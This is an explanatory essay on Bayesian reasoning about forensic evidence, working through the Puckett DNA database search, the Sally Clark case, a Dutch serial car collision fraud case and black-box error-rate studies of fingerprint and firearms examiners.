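A match bears directly on who left a trace, but a court also has to decide what that person did and whether it was a crime. Forensic scientists sort propositions about these questions into source, activity and offence levels. "The victim left the stains" is a source-level proposition, "Smith stabbed the victim" is an activity-level proposition, and "Smith is guilty of manslaughter" is an offence-level proposition.

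Suppose that DNA on the door handle of a burgled flat matches a neighbour, with a random match probability of 1 in a million. He says he visited the flat the day before the burglary. Suppose also that the probability of finding his DNA on the handle is 0.6 if he was the burglar and 0.3 if he only visited. The likelihood ratio is then a million for the neighbour rather than someone else having left the DNA, but 2 (0.6/0.3) for his being the burglar rather than only a visitor.

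An innocent suspect can match because he left the DNA for an innocent reason, which is often far more likely than a coincidental match. It would therefore be wrong to use 1 in a million as the probability of a match if he is innocent, even if we then applied Bayes' rule correctly.

Other features of a trace can help show what somebody did. Mortera and Dawid describe a fictitious burglary in which an intruder punches a security guard, whose nose bleeds. The police later arrest a man with a spray of blood of the guard's type on the front and right sleeve of his jumper. The blood type helps to show whose blood it is, while the spray pattern helps to show how it got there, because the pattern is more likely if the man was close to the guard when the punch landed than if he brushed against the blood afterwards. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an expert might testify that the bloodstains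 on a jacket are ten times more likely if its wearer hit the victim than if he did not. Even if he did hit the victim, whether this was a crime depends on other facts, such as whether he was defending himself.

In some cases, the question of who left the trace is closely linked to the question of who committed the crime. If the trace is semen from the body of a woman who was raped and murdered, whoever left it is very likely to be the killer. The main uncertainty is then who left the semen, as in the trial of John Puckett.

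### The Puckett case

In December 1972, somebody sexually assaulted and murdered Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. The police reopened the case three decades later and found a slide with sperm from the attacker. *DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, 2008) reports that a 2004 search of California's offender database linked DNA from the sperm to Puckett, who was about 70 and had a history of rape.

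The DNA had badly deteriorated. Laboratories usually compare 13 markers, places in the genome where people differ, but only five and a half were usable. According to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*, an analyst added some faint, inconclusive markers to reach the minimum needed for a search. Of the 338,000 profiles in the database, only Puckett's matched.

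At the 2008 trial, the jury heard that the random match probability was 1 in 1.1 million. No other physical evidence linked Puckett to the crime, and none of the 26 fingerprints from the apartment was his. Three women testified about sexual attacks for which he had been convicted in 1977. Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) reports that the judge did not let the defence tell the jury about the database search or present its own statistic of 1 in 3. The jury convicted Puckett of first-degree murder.

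The defence had multiplied 1 in 1.1 million by the 338,000 people in the database, which gives 0.31. This is the expected number of chance matches if nobody in the database left the sperm. The probability of at least one chance match is slightly lower, at 26 per cent. Washington Monthly calls 1 in 3 the chance of a false match in Puckett's case, and a juror said that hearing it would have "changed a lot of things". But it is the probability that a search of innocent people would find a match. Treating it as the probability that Puckett was innocent is another case of the transposed conditional.

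The prosecutor instead estimated how many men in California would have had the profile. The state had 18 million residents in 1972, about half of them men, so only eight or nine men would have had it, and Puckett was one of them. The prosecutor presented this as proof of guilt. But with no other evidence, the probability that Puckett was the source would be only about 11 per cent, or one in nine.

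### Does a database search weaken a match?

The defence's multiplication followed the advice of the US National Research Council. *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) traces how this advice changed. In 1992, the council recommended using a database match only as a reason to test additional markers, and telling the jury only how rare the additional results were. Suppose the original profile has a random match probability of 1 in 10 million and the additional markers have a probability of 1 in a million. If the markers are independent, the combined probability is 1 in 10 trillion, but the jury would hear only 1 in a million. In Puckett's case, the laboratory had used up the sample, so the 1992 advice would have left the prosecution with no DNA evidence to present.

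In 1996, the council recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of people in the database. It compared a database search to repeated coin tosses. If somebody tosses 20 coins and they all land heads, that is evidence that the coins are biased, because the chance of this with fair coins is about 1 in a million. But if somebody keeps repeating the experiment, even fair coins will eventually all land heads. Similarly, a larger database is more likely to contain somebody who matches by chance.

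The Danish statistician Anders Stockmarr reached a similar conclusion in 1999 using likelihood ratios. He argued that before the search, nobody had any reason to propose that this particular man left the trace, but investigators could propose that somebody in the database did. If exactly one person matches, the likelihood ratio for that explanation is 1/(ng), where n is the number of people in the database and g is the random match probability. In Puckett's case, it is 1.1 million / 338,000, or about 3.3.

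Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had already argued the opposite. The court wants to know whether the defendant left the trace, not whether somebody in the database did. The probability that an innocent defendant would match does not depend on how many other people the police tested. The search also eliminated the people who did not match as alternative sources, which makes the case against the defendant slightly stronger.

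If a database contained everybody in the world and only one person matched, that person would have to be the source. Yet the search was certain to produce a match, so if a greater chance of finding a match made the evidence weaker, this match would be worthless as evidence. The council accepted that a search of the whole population should be conclusive, but Donnelly and Friedman object that it gave no way to reconcile this with its rule.

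Balding and Donnelly also consider a suspect whom police found by ordinary detective work and whose DNA matches. His lawyer could ask the police to search a database of a million other people. If nobody else matched, the lawyer could claim that the evidence against his client had become a million times weaker, although the search had ruled out a million other people.

Donnelly and Friedman offer a different comparison with coins. Somebody drops a biased coin into a piggy bank full of coins that look the same. You take out a handful and toss each coin 20 times. One lands heads every time, while the others land heads about half the time. The more ordinary coins you have tested, the more reason you have to think that this one is the biased coin. The council's comparison concerns whether any coins are biased at all, whereas in a criminal case somebody certainly left the trace and the uncertainty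 is about who it was.

### Why both likelihood ratios give the same answer

Stockmarr's likelihood ratio and Balding and Donnelly's differ enormously, but they are for different explanations, which also have different priors. Let N be the number of people who could have left the trace, now including the suspect, and suppose each is equally likely beforehand to have left it. The police search n of these people, and only the suspect matches.

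For the explanation that the suspect is the source, the prior odds are 1/(N − 1). If he is, he certainly matches, and the probability that none of the other n − 1 people in the database does is (1 − g)ⁿ⁻¹. If he is not, there are two possibilities. The source may be somebody else in the database, but then that person would have matched, so the evidence could not have occurred. Or the source may be outside the database, which has a probability of (N − n)/(N − 1). In that case, the suspect must match by chance while the others do not, with a probability of g(1 − g)ⁿ⁻¹. The factor (1 − g)ⁿ⁻¹ cancels, leaving

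Likelihood ratio = (N − 1) / [(N − n)g]

Posterior odds = [1/(N − 1)] × (N − 1) / [(N − n)g] = 1 / [(N − n)g]

For the explanation that somebody in the database is the source, the prior odds are n/(N − n). If this is true, the source matches and the others must not, which again has a probability of (1 − g)ⁿ⁻¹. If it is false, any one of the n people could be the one who matches by chance, so the probability of exactly one match is ng(1 − g)ⁿ⁻¹. This gives

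Likelihood ratio = 1/(ng)

Posterior odds = [n/(N − n)] × [1/(ng)] = 1 / [(N − n)g]

In both cases, the posterior probability is

P(source | search result) = 1 / [1 + (N − n)g]

Once the suspect is the only person in the database who matches, "somebody in the database is the source" can be true only if he is the source. The two statements must therefore have the same probability, which is why the results agree. The formula is also the same as the island formula, with N − n as the number of other people who have not been ruled out.

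If 2 million men could have left the sperm in the Sylvester case, the figures for Puckett are:

| | Puckett is the source | Somebody in the database is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 2 million | 1 to 4.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.32 million | 3.3 |
| Posterior odds | 0.66 to 1 | 0.66 to 1 |
| Posterior probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The search left 1.66 million men untested, of whom about 1.5 would match by chance. Puckett is therefore one of about 2.5 men expected to have the profile, so the probability that he left the trace is about 0.40. If the police had picked him at random and tested nobody else, the probability would have been 0.35, so the search slightly strengthened the case against him. This calculation assumes that all 338,000 people in the database could have been the killer. Some must have been children in 1972, and ruling them out would add no evidence against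 Puckett, so a more careful calculation would give a probability between 0.35 and 0.40.

The number of possible culprits matters much more. If it were 9 million, about the number of men in California in 1972, the probability would be 0.11. The probability also depends on whether everyone was equally likely to be the source before the match was found. Donnelly and Friedman let each person in the database be m times as likely to be the source as a person outside it, which multiplies the posterior odds by m. The Californian database held sex offenders and violent criminals, so m might well be more than 1. If it were 10, Puckett's probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.87. But a jury that has also heard about his earlier crimes must not count that information twice.

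*The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* compares the dispute with the problem of two stains. In both, changing the explanations being compared changes the likelihood ratio, and a change in the prior offsets this.

The same match can even make one explanation less likely and the other more likely. Suppose the profile in Puckett's case had been more common, with a random match probability of 1 in 100,000. We would then expect about three chance matches among the 338,000 people in the database, plus the source's own match if the source was in it. Finding only one match would lower the probability that the source was in the database from 17 to 6 per cent. But it would raise the probability that the matching man was the source from 1 in 2 million to the same 6 per cent. If an expert reported only the likelihood ratio for the source being in the database, 0.3, the match would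 look like evidence in the man's favour.

The practical objection to reporting Stockmarr's likelihood ratio in court is that jurors, as Donnelly and Friedman point out, think about whether the defendant left the trace, not whether somebody in a database did. If they combined a ratio of 3.3 with prior odds of 1 to 2 million for Puckett, they would get posterior odds of about 1 to 600,000 instead of the correct 2 to 3. But a jury that hears only "1 in 1.1 million" may commit the prosecutor's fallacy and think that Puckett is almost certainly the source.

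*The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) reports that most experts prefer the likelihood ratio to multiplying by the size of the database. *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects* (Kaye, 2008) also supports letting juries hear the unadjusted random match probability, but criticises the reasoning of courts that have allowed it. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) still describes the dispute as unresolved. However, both sides get the same probability that the suspect left the trace if they start from the same assumptions.

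Puckett's probability is low because many men could have left the sperm and little evidence separates him from the rest, not because he was found through a database search. A suspect found through ordinary evidence usually has a much higher prior. Balding and Donnelly accept that the overall case against somebody found in a database may therefore be much weaker, even though the DNA evidence is slightly stronger. Other evidence can still make such a case strong. If it were independent of the match and had a likelihood ratio of 100, it would raise Puckett's probability from 0.40 to 0.985.

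A search can produce very weak evidence if it counts many combinations of features as a match. Pollanen imagines a surveillance system that monitors 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and purchases made, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The probability of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the system flags anyone who matches any 15 or more of the 1,000. An innocent person has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being flagged, so in a city of a million innocent people the system would flag about 226. If there were also one guilty person, and the system was certain to flag him, the probability that any given flagged person was guilty would be only 1 in 227. In a DNA search, by contrast, the crime sample fixes the profile in advance, and anyone in the database would have to match that profile.

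## What if the evidence is improbable under every explanation, or the list of explanations is incomplete?

A forensic match is almost certain under one explanation, but some evidence is improbable under every explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child abuse case in which the prosecution shows that the child rocks back and forth and that only 3 per cent of non-abused children do. If only 3 per cent of abused children rock too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence either way. It is a mistake to treat the rocking as incriminating because it is improbable under one explanation, without checking how probable it is under the other. This mistake is harder to spot when the evidence is a rare tragedy, such as the deaths of two babies in one family.

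### The Sally Clark case

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose first son, Christopher, died suddenly in December 1996, aged 11 weeks. Her second son, Harry, died in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. The prosecution accused her of killing both. The main alternative explanation was sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, in which a baby dies suddenly and doctors can find no cause. In November 1999, a jury convicted her of both murders by a majority of 10 to 2.

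The paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow had told the jury that the probability of two SIDS deaths in a family like the Clarks was 1 in 73 million. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, a statistician's report for Clark's appeal, traces this figure to a study of about 470,000 births, which recorded 363 SIDS deaths. The study identified three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. For families with none of these, such as the Clarks, it gave a rate of one SIDS death in 8,543 births. Meadow's figure is the square of this rate.

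Squaring the rate is correct only if one SIDS death does not change the risk to the next child. But brothers share genes and surroundings, so a first death makes it more probable that the second child is also vulnerable. The rate was also uncertain. By Dawid's rough reconstruction, it may have rested on as few as four deaths, and the true rate could have been about three times as high. That alone would raise the probability from 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million. Allowing for all the problems, Dawid thought it hard to rule out a probability of 1 in a million or higher.

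Dawid considered another omission far more important: nobody at the trial had asked how rare double murder is. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, the authorities classified 14 as victims of murder in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a probability of 1 in 2.2 billion for two murders in one family. If 1 in 73 million were enough to rule out SIDS, 1 in 2.2 billion would be more than enough to rule out murder. (Squaring is no better justified here, since a parent who has killed one child may be more likely than other parents to kill a second.)

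Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. According to LCCSA's *R v Sally Clark* (2000), the judges accepted that the trial judge had made a mistake about the statistics, but thought the other evidence overwhelming. Her supporters then discovered that the pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. This was the main reason the court quashed the convictions in January 2003. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) adds that the statistical evidence alone would probably have been reason enough, had the lawyers argued it fully.

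The same judgment contains a transposed conditional. It states that if the jury had decided one of the deaths was not SIDS, the chance that the other was SIDS was 1 in 8,543. But 1 in 8,543 is the probability that a newborn baby in such a family will die of SIDS. For a baby who has already died suddenly, the probability is far higher. In the study as a whole, SIDS accounted for 363 of 456 sudden unexpected deaths, or 80 per cent.

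### Two ways to arrange the calculation

Suppose that two babies die of unexplained natural causes in 1 in 850,000 families like the Clarks, and that the mother kills two babies in 1 in 1.7 million. Among 1.7 million such families, we would expect two to lose both babies naturally and one to lose them to murder. If we know only that both babies died, the probability of murder is one in three. Mackor and Prakken chose these figures in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events* to illustrate the reasoning, and do not present the result as Clark's actual probability of guilt.

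Dawid showed that Bayes' rule can reach this answer in two ways. One is to compare "Clark killed both babies" with "Clark did not kill both babies", which includes the possibility that the babies lived, as they do in nearly every family. Two deaths are certain if she killed both babies and have a probability of about 1 in 850,000 if she did not, so the likelihood ratio is about 850,000. But the prior odds that she killed both are about 1 to 1.7 million.

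The other way is to compare "both babies died because Clark killed them" with "both babies died of natural causes". The deaths are certain under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Double natural deaths are twice as common as double murders, so the prior odds of murder are 1 to 2.

| | Killed both or did not | Killed both or both died naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of murder | 1 to 1.7 million | 1 to 2 |
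| Likelihood ratio of the deaths | 850,000 | 1 |
| Posterior odds of murder | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Posterior probability of murder | 33% | 33% |

Both arrangements are correct, but mixing them gives a wrong answer. A juror might hear the likelihood ratio of 850,000 and multiply it by prior odds of 1 to 2, because murder and natural death seem the only possibilities worth considering. The resulting odds of 425,000 to 1 in favour of murder are wrong because they count the rarity of natural deaths twice. Mackor and Prakken prefer the second arrangement because it makes people compare the two rare events directly. They hypothesise that it would mislead fewer people but have not tested this.

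The medical evidence can then change the odds. In Dawid's invented example, the signs found on the bodies had a probability of 1 in 20 if the babies were murdered and 1 in 100 if they died of SIDS. The signs are improbable in both cases, but the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying odds of 1 to 2 by this ratio raises the probability of murder from 33 to 71 per cent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Fenton and Neil's model of the whole case, which starts with a 7.9 per cent probability of guilt. Bruising on both boys and the absence of any sign of disease raise this to 70 per cent. If the first boy did show signs of disease, the probability falls to 0.5 per cent, although the undisclosed results actually came from Harry, the second boy. In this model, the medical findings affect the probability of guilt much more than the initial comparison of rare events does.

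That comparison is also very sensitive to the figures chosen. The Encyclopedia uses a hypothetical rate of 100 babies murdered by their mothers per million. Treating two deaths in a family as independent gives 1 in 100 million for double murder, and comparing this with Meadow's 1 in 73 million for two SIDS deaths gives a 42 per cent probability of murder. Using Dawid's 1 in 2.2 billion for double murder instead would give 3 per cent. Neither percentage is reliable, because both come from squaring the rates for single deaths, which assumes independence. Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the law*, says that people on both sides of the case relied on dubious statistical arguments.

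### Violent husbands and murdered wives

Kay (2003), in *What is the chance of your being guilty*, discusses Clark's case together with that of O. J. Simpson, the American football star tried for murdering his former wife Nicole. Kay observes that every account of what happened in such cases is improbable, because courts hear about bizarre and unlikely events. The rarity of murder would have helped Clark's defence but was neglected, whereas Simpson's defence used it misleadingly.

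Simpson had been violent towards Nicole, and his side argued that this proved little because very few men who beat their wives go on to kill them. The statistician I. J. Good replied that the argument left out the crucial fact that somebody had murdered her. The relevant figure is therefore the proportion of murdered women with violent husbands who were killed by those husbands.

In an invented example, 25 of 100,000 women with violent husbands are murdered by their husbands in a given year, and 5 by somebody else. Only 1 in 4,000 of the husbands murders his wife that year, but that figure includes the 99,970 women who are not murdered. Among the 30 who are, the husband is the murderer in 25 cases, or 83 per cent.

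The beatings are evidence against the husband because a murdered woman is less likely to have been killed by her husband if he did not beat her. Suppose that among 100,000 women whose husbands do not beat them, husbands murder 2 and other people murder 5. The husband would then be the murderer in only 2 of the 7 cases, or 29 per cent. Even the 83 per cent for husbands who beat their wives would be only a starting point for a trial, since the jury would also hear other evidence, such as an alibi or a blood match.

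### The serial car collision case

More recently, a Dutch couple had 56 collisions in car parks over 74 months. Prosecutors charged them with causing the collisions deliberately to defraud insurers, while the couple said they were poor drivers. An expert from the Netherlands Forensic Institute reported that the collisions were more than a million times as probable under one explanation as under another. Mackor and Prakken give the explanations she compared:

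- The couple had a normal risk of accidental collisions, and a large number of their collisions had a systematic cause.
- The couple had an extremely high risk of accidental collisions, and all of their collisions were accidental.

The expert used insurance data to put the probability of 56 collisions under the second explanation at less than 1 in a million. Under the first explanation, she put it at 0.91, which was the probability that a couple with a normal risk would have no accidental collisions during the period. This makes sense only if the couple deliberately caused exactly 56 collisions, because the total would then be 56 as long as they had no accidents as well.

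The expert's report did not disclose this assumption. "A large number" could have meant 20 collisions or 80, and very few drivers would deliberately cause exactly 56. If the likelihood is calculated for exactly 56 staged collisions, the prior must also be the probability of staging exactly 56. A judge who combined the reported ratio with the prior probability of staging any large number would overstate the case against the couple, much like the juror who mixed Dawid's two arrangements.

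The two explanations also left out other possibilities. Mackor and Prakken mention one, that the couple could have been normal drivers whose collisions were all accidental. This omission probably made little difference, because a couple with only a 9 per cent chance of any accident in the period would almost never have 56. A more plausible missing explanation is that they were poor drivers who also caused some of the collisions on purpose. Without a complete list, the odds between the two explanations do not determine the probability of fraud.

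The trial court convicted the couple, relying partly on an insurers' study about a driver who had been in 15 collisions in nine years. According to the study, so many collisions were extremely unlikely to be a coincidence and therefore must have had another cause. This inference again transposes the conditional. An appeal court also convicted the couple, without referring to the study. The couple then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled when Mackor and Prakken published their analysis in February 2026.

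The convictions may still have been right, because witnesses had described the same method in all the collisions. Stichting VBV's *Stel betrokken bij 80 aanrijdingen int bijna 2 ton verzekeringsgeld* reports that what appears to be the same couple would drive up at speed when somebody reversed out of a parking space, and that the other driver always had to pay for the damage. Poor drivers would probably have a wider variety of accidents and be to blame for some of them, so this pattern is evidence of fraud beyond the number of collisions.

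### The likelihood of a vague explanation

"A large number of the collisions had a systematic cause" does not by itself tell us how probable 56 collisions would be. To get the likelihood of a vague explanation, one has to divide it into specific versions and average their likelihoods, weighting each by how probable that version would be if the vague explanation were true. If the versions of H are V₁, V₂ and so on up to Vₙ, and exactly one of them must be true if H is, then

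P(E | H) = P(V₁ | H) × P(E | V₁) + … + P(Vₙ | H) × P(E | Vₙ)

Suppose a man accused of hitting somebody has spatters of the victim's blood on his jacket. "He did not hit the victim" is vague, because the probability of the stains depends on where he was and what he was doing. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

| What he did instead | Probability if he did not hit the victim | Likelihood of the stains | Product |
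|---|---|---|---|
| Was somewhere else | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Stood nearby | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0080 |
| Gave first aid | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0189 |

If the probability of the stains is 0.60 when he did hit the victim, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.0189, or about 32. An unweighted average of the three likelihoods would be 0.20, giving a ratio of only 3. But if reliable witnesses saw him give first aid, that rules out the other two versions, and the ratio falls from 32 to 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2. The stains can therefore be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on what else the court knows.

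The same method works for the car collisions. Suppose that if the couple staged many collisions, they were equally likely to have staged any number from 10 to 109. Each of these 100 versions then has a weight of 0.01. The version with exactly 56 staged collisions contributes 0.01 × 0.91, or 0.0091, to the likelihood. Versions with slightly fewer staged collisions, plus one or more accidents, bring the total to about 0.01. Using this likelihood instead of 0.91 would reduce a ratio of 1 million to about 11,000. That is still strong evidence, but the prior odds also matter, because couples who stage dozens of collisions and drivers who have dozens of accidents are both rare.

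Adding details to an explanation can also make it fit the evidence perfectly. A defence lawyer faced with a DNA match could propose that the trace came from "an unknown person who happens to have the defendant's profile". The match is certain under this explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that somebody could invent an explanation like this for any evidence. But if the profile has a random match probability of 1 in a million, the prior probability of this explanation is a million times lower than that of "an unknown person left the trace". The added detail raises the likelihood and lowers the prior by the same factor, so the posterior odds do not change.

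### What a missing explanation does

The Encyclopedia also gives an example in which two robbers, Fred and Bill, attack a man, who is struck on the head and dies. It then emerges that he had a heart attack six months earlier. The heart attack is equally probable whether Fred or Bill struck the fatal blow, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. But it makes both explanations less probable, because the man may not have died from the blow.

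Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.45 for Fred, 0.45 for Bill and 0.10 for some other cause of death. If the earlier heart attack has a probability of 0.05 under each of the first two explanations and 0.50 under the third, the posteriors are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53. Someone who considered only Fred and Bill would give each of them 0.50 before and after learning about the heart attack.

The effect of a missing explanation depends on its prior and its likelihood. In the workshop fire described earlier, petrol traces raised the probability of arson to 0.51, with an electrical fault and a dropped cigarette as the other possible causes. Suppose the investigator had overlooked a petrol generator that might have leaked and caught fire. Its prior is only 0.04, but the probability of petrol traces if it caused the fire is 0.95. Reducing the other three priors by 4 per cent to make room for it gives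 these results:

| Explanation | Posterior without the generator | Posterior with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical fault | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Dropped cigarette | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Arson | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Petrol generator | Not listed | 0.33 |

The odds between any two of the original explanations are unchanged, but each has lost about a third of its probability. If petrol had been no more probable after a generator fire than after an electrical fault, adding the generator would have reduced the probability of arson by less than one percentage point.

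A missing explanation can matter even more when the evidence is improbable under all the listed ones. Suppose the petrol traces had been 100 times less probable under each of the three original explanations. The ratios between their likelihoods would not change, so arson would still have a posterior probability of 0.51 if the generator were left off the list. Adding the generator would reduce the probability of arson to 0.01 and give a generator fire a probability of 0.98.

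A very low likelihood does not prove that an explanation is missing from the list. Every exact sequence of heads and tails in 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 1 in a million. This is a reason to doubt that the coin is fair only if another explanation, with a reasonable prior, makes the observed sequence much more probable.

Nobody can list every possible cause of a fire, but an investigator can add "something else" to the list and calculate the most it could change the probability of arson. Suppose the investigator gives it a prior of 0.01. Its likelihood is unknown but cannot be more than 1. With the original likelihoods, the probability of arson must be between 0.45 and 0.51. If the three original likelihoods were 100 times lower, the probability of arson could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.51, and the investigator would need to look for other causes before drawing a conclusion.

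Leaving out an explanation can help either the prosecution or the defence. In Clark's case, one baby could have died naturally and the other been murdered. *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* notes that the statisticians discussed a choice between double SIDS and double murder, but the lawyers did not argue the case that way in court. The jury had to reach a separate verdict on each death. Suppose that for every family with two murders, there are two families with two natural deaths and one with a death of each kind. Including the mixed case lowers the probability that the mother killed both babies from 1/3 to 1/4, but raises the probability that she killed at least one from 1/3 to 1/2.

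Mackor and Prakken recommend that experts normally not report a likelihood ratio for two explanations that cannot reasonably be treated as exhaustive. If experts do report one, they should warn the court that it cannot calculate the probability of either explanation. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a complete list of explanations can be impractical. In a paternity case, for example, experts usually compare the accused man with an unrelated man, although one of his relatives could be the father. Mackor and Prakken accept that a court may treat two explanations as exhaustive if the evidence points to no others, provided it is ready to reconsider when new evidence appears.

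### Clusters of deaths in hospitals

When a nurse is present at an unusual number of deaths, murder and coincidence may seem to be the only explanations. A court convicted the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering seven patients. *Recognising and Avoiding Fallacies in Interpreting Statistical Evidence* (Prakken, 2021) reports that an expert put the probability of so many natural deaths while the same nurse was on duty at 1 in 342 million. Other statisticians later found serious errors in this estimate and argued that the judges and prosecutors had also misinterpreted it. The courts reopened the case and acquitted her.

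Even a correct figure of 1 in 342 million would not have been the probability that she was innocent. Nurses who murder patients are also very rare, and a nurse can be present at many deaths for reasons other than murder or pure chance, such as working more night shifts than her colleagues or caring for sicker patients.

Suppose that 2 out of a million nurses murder enough patients to produce a striking cluster of deaths, and that each nurse has a 1 in 342 million probability of such a cluster by chance. We would expect 0.003 chance clusters among the million nurses, so a nurse with a cluster would have a 99.9 per cent probability of being a murderer. But suppose 10,000 of the nurses care for especially sick patients, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of a similar cluster. We would then expect another 20 innocent nurses with clusters, and the probability of murder would fall to 2 in 22, or 9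 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show why we may learn little about guilt from a tiny probability of coincidence. A cluster of hospital deaths may involve no murder at all, whereas in the Sylvester case somebody had certainly committed a murder and the question was who. The number of suspicious deaths may also be unreliable if investigators decide which deaths are suspicious after learning who was on duty, because they could then classify more of the deaths on a particular nurse's shifts as suspicious, whether or not she had harmed anyone.

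## Where do the likelihoods come from, and when may they be multiplied?

Estimating a likelihood requires finding out how often the evidence occurs when an explanation is true. For a medical test, researchers test people whose condition they also establish by a more reliable method, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up. The sensitivity and specificity they measure depend on who took part.

### Severe and mild cases

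"The patient has the disease" is a vague explanation because it covers both severe and mild cases, so a test's sensitivity is an average over them. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of severe cases and 40 per cent of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 80 per cent in a hospital where 80 per cent of the cases are severe, but 50 per cent in a screening clinic where only 20 per cent are severe.

Specificity also depends on who is tested. Suppose the false positive rate is 2 per cent for healthy people and 20 per cent for people with another illness that resembles the disease. In a study that compares the hospital's patients with healthy volunteers, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. If half the people without the disease at the clinic have the other illness, the false positive rate there is 11 per cent and the ratio is 0.50 / 0.11, or about 4.5.

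In the NHS-Galleri trial, the blood test's sensitivity fell between the first year and the third. Judging by the published predictive values, the likelihood ratio of a positive result fell with it, from about 85 to about 54.

### Relevant populations and measured features

A forensic likelihood often comes from a frequency, such as a random match probability. That frequency must be taken from the relevant population, which is the people who might have left the trace if the defendant did not. Suppose a burglar left a work boot print at a factory. One in 500 people in the city wear that type of boot, but the factory issues it to a quarter of its staff. The likelihood ratio of a match is 500 if the alternative is that somebody from the city broke in, and 4 if the alternative is that another employee did.

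Glass has no fixed types to count, so scientists measure it and model the measurements. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, uses 1,053 panes from casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. A laser vaporises a speck of each pane, and an instrument measures the amounts of 18 elements relative to silicon. The model describes how much repeated measurements of one pane vary and how much panes differ. The likelihood ratio is the similarity of the two samples being compared divided by their typicality, meaning how often glass from elsewhere would give such measurements.

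Suppose a glass fragment on a suspect's jumper closely resembles the glass of a broken window, and 60 per cent of fragments from that window would give measurements in the same narrow range. If 3 in 100 other panes would too, the likelihood ratio is 20. If the glass is unusual and only 3 in 10,000 would, the ratio is 2,000.

A simpler method gives each pair of samples one score for how different they are, then measures how often such a score occurs for samples from the same source and for samples from different sources. This discards information about rarity, so the common glass and the unusual glass would get the same likelihood ratio if they had the same score.

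### Testing the examiners

Fingerprint and firearms examiners usually give the court an opinion instead of a measurement. The evidence is then the opinion, and its two likelihoods are the probability that an examiner would give it if the samples came from the same source and the probability that an examiner would give it if they came from different sources. Researchers estimate these probabilities in "black-box" studies, in which examiners judge samples whose origin the researchers know.

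Records of ordinary casework are not enough to estimate a likelihood. *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that a review of more than 10,000 alerts by police sniffer dogs in New South Wales found that 74 per cent were false. This figure is the probability of no drugs given an alert, whereas the likelihood is the probability of an alert given no drugs. Estimating the likelihood would also require counting the people without drugs whom the dogs passed without alerting.

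In the latest large fingerprint study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners compared prints of the kind found at crime scenes with prints from an FBI database. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, explain that each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs without knowing the proportions. Dividing the two percentages for each answer gives its likelihood ratio:

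| Examiner's answer | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | about 300 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.9 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | 0.06 |

The false positive rate of 0.2 per cent is about 20 mistakes in 11,394 responses, and one examiner made most of them. No two examiners made the same false identification. A 2011 study had a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, according to the National Institute of Justice. The database has since grown and now produces more similar non-matching prints, but the newer study found no evidence that this led to more false identifications.

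*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a study in which 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons. The estimated false positive rates were 0.66 per cent for bullets (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 1.42 per cent) and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) uses data from the same research to calculate that an identification has a likelihood ratio of 97 for bullets and 92 for cartridge cases.

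Individual samples differ widely from these averages. Aggadi and colleagues also estimated a ratio for each pair from how the examiners' answers were spread between identification and elimination. Among the bullet pairs that most examiners identified as coming from the same gun, the ratios ranged from about 5 to more than 100,000. Examiners report "identification" whatever the ratio, and people tend to take the word as stronger support than a ratio of 100,000.

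In the more recent study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, by Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons involving several makes of gun and ammunition and some damaged bullets. The researchers advise against giving one overall error rate, because the rates varied so much with the gun, the ammunition, the damage and the examiner. Every false identification involved two guns of the same calibre with the same number and width of rifling grooves, and two examiners made more than half of these mistakes, according to NIST's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025). A court would therefore learn little about a hard comparison from an error rate for easy ones.

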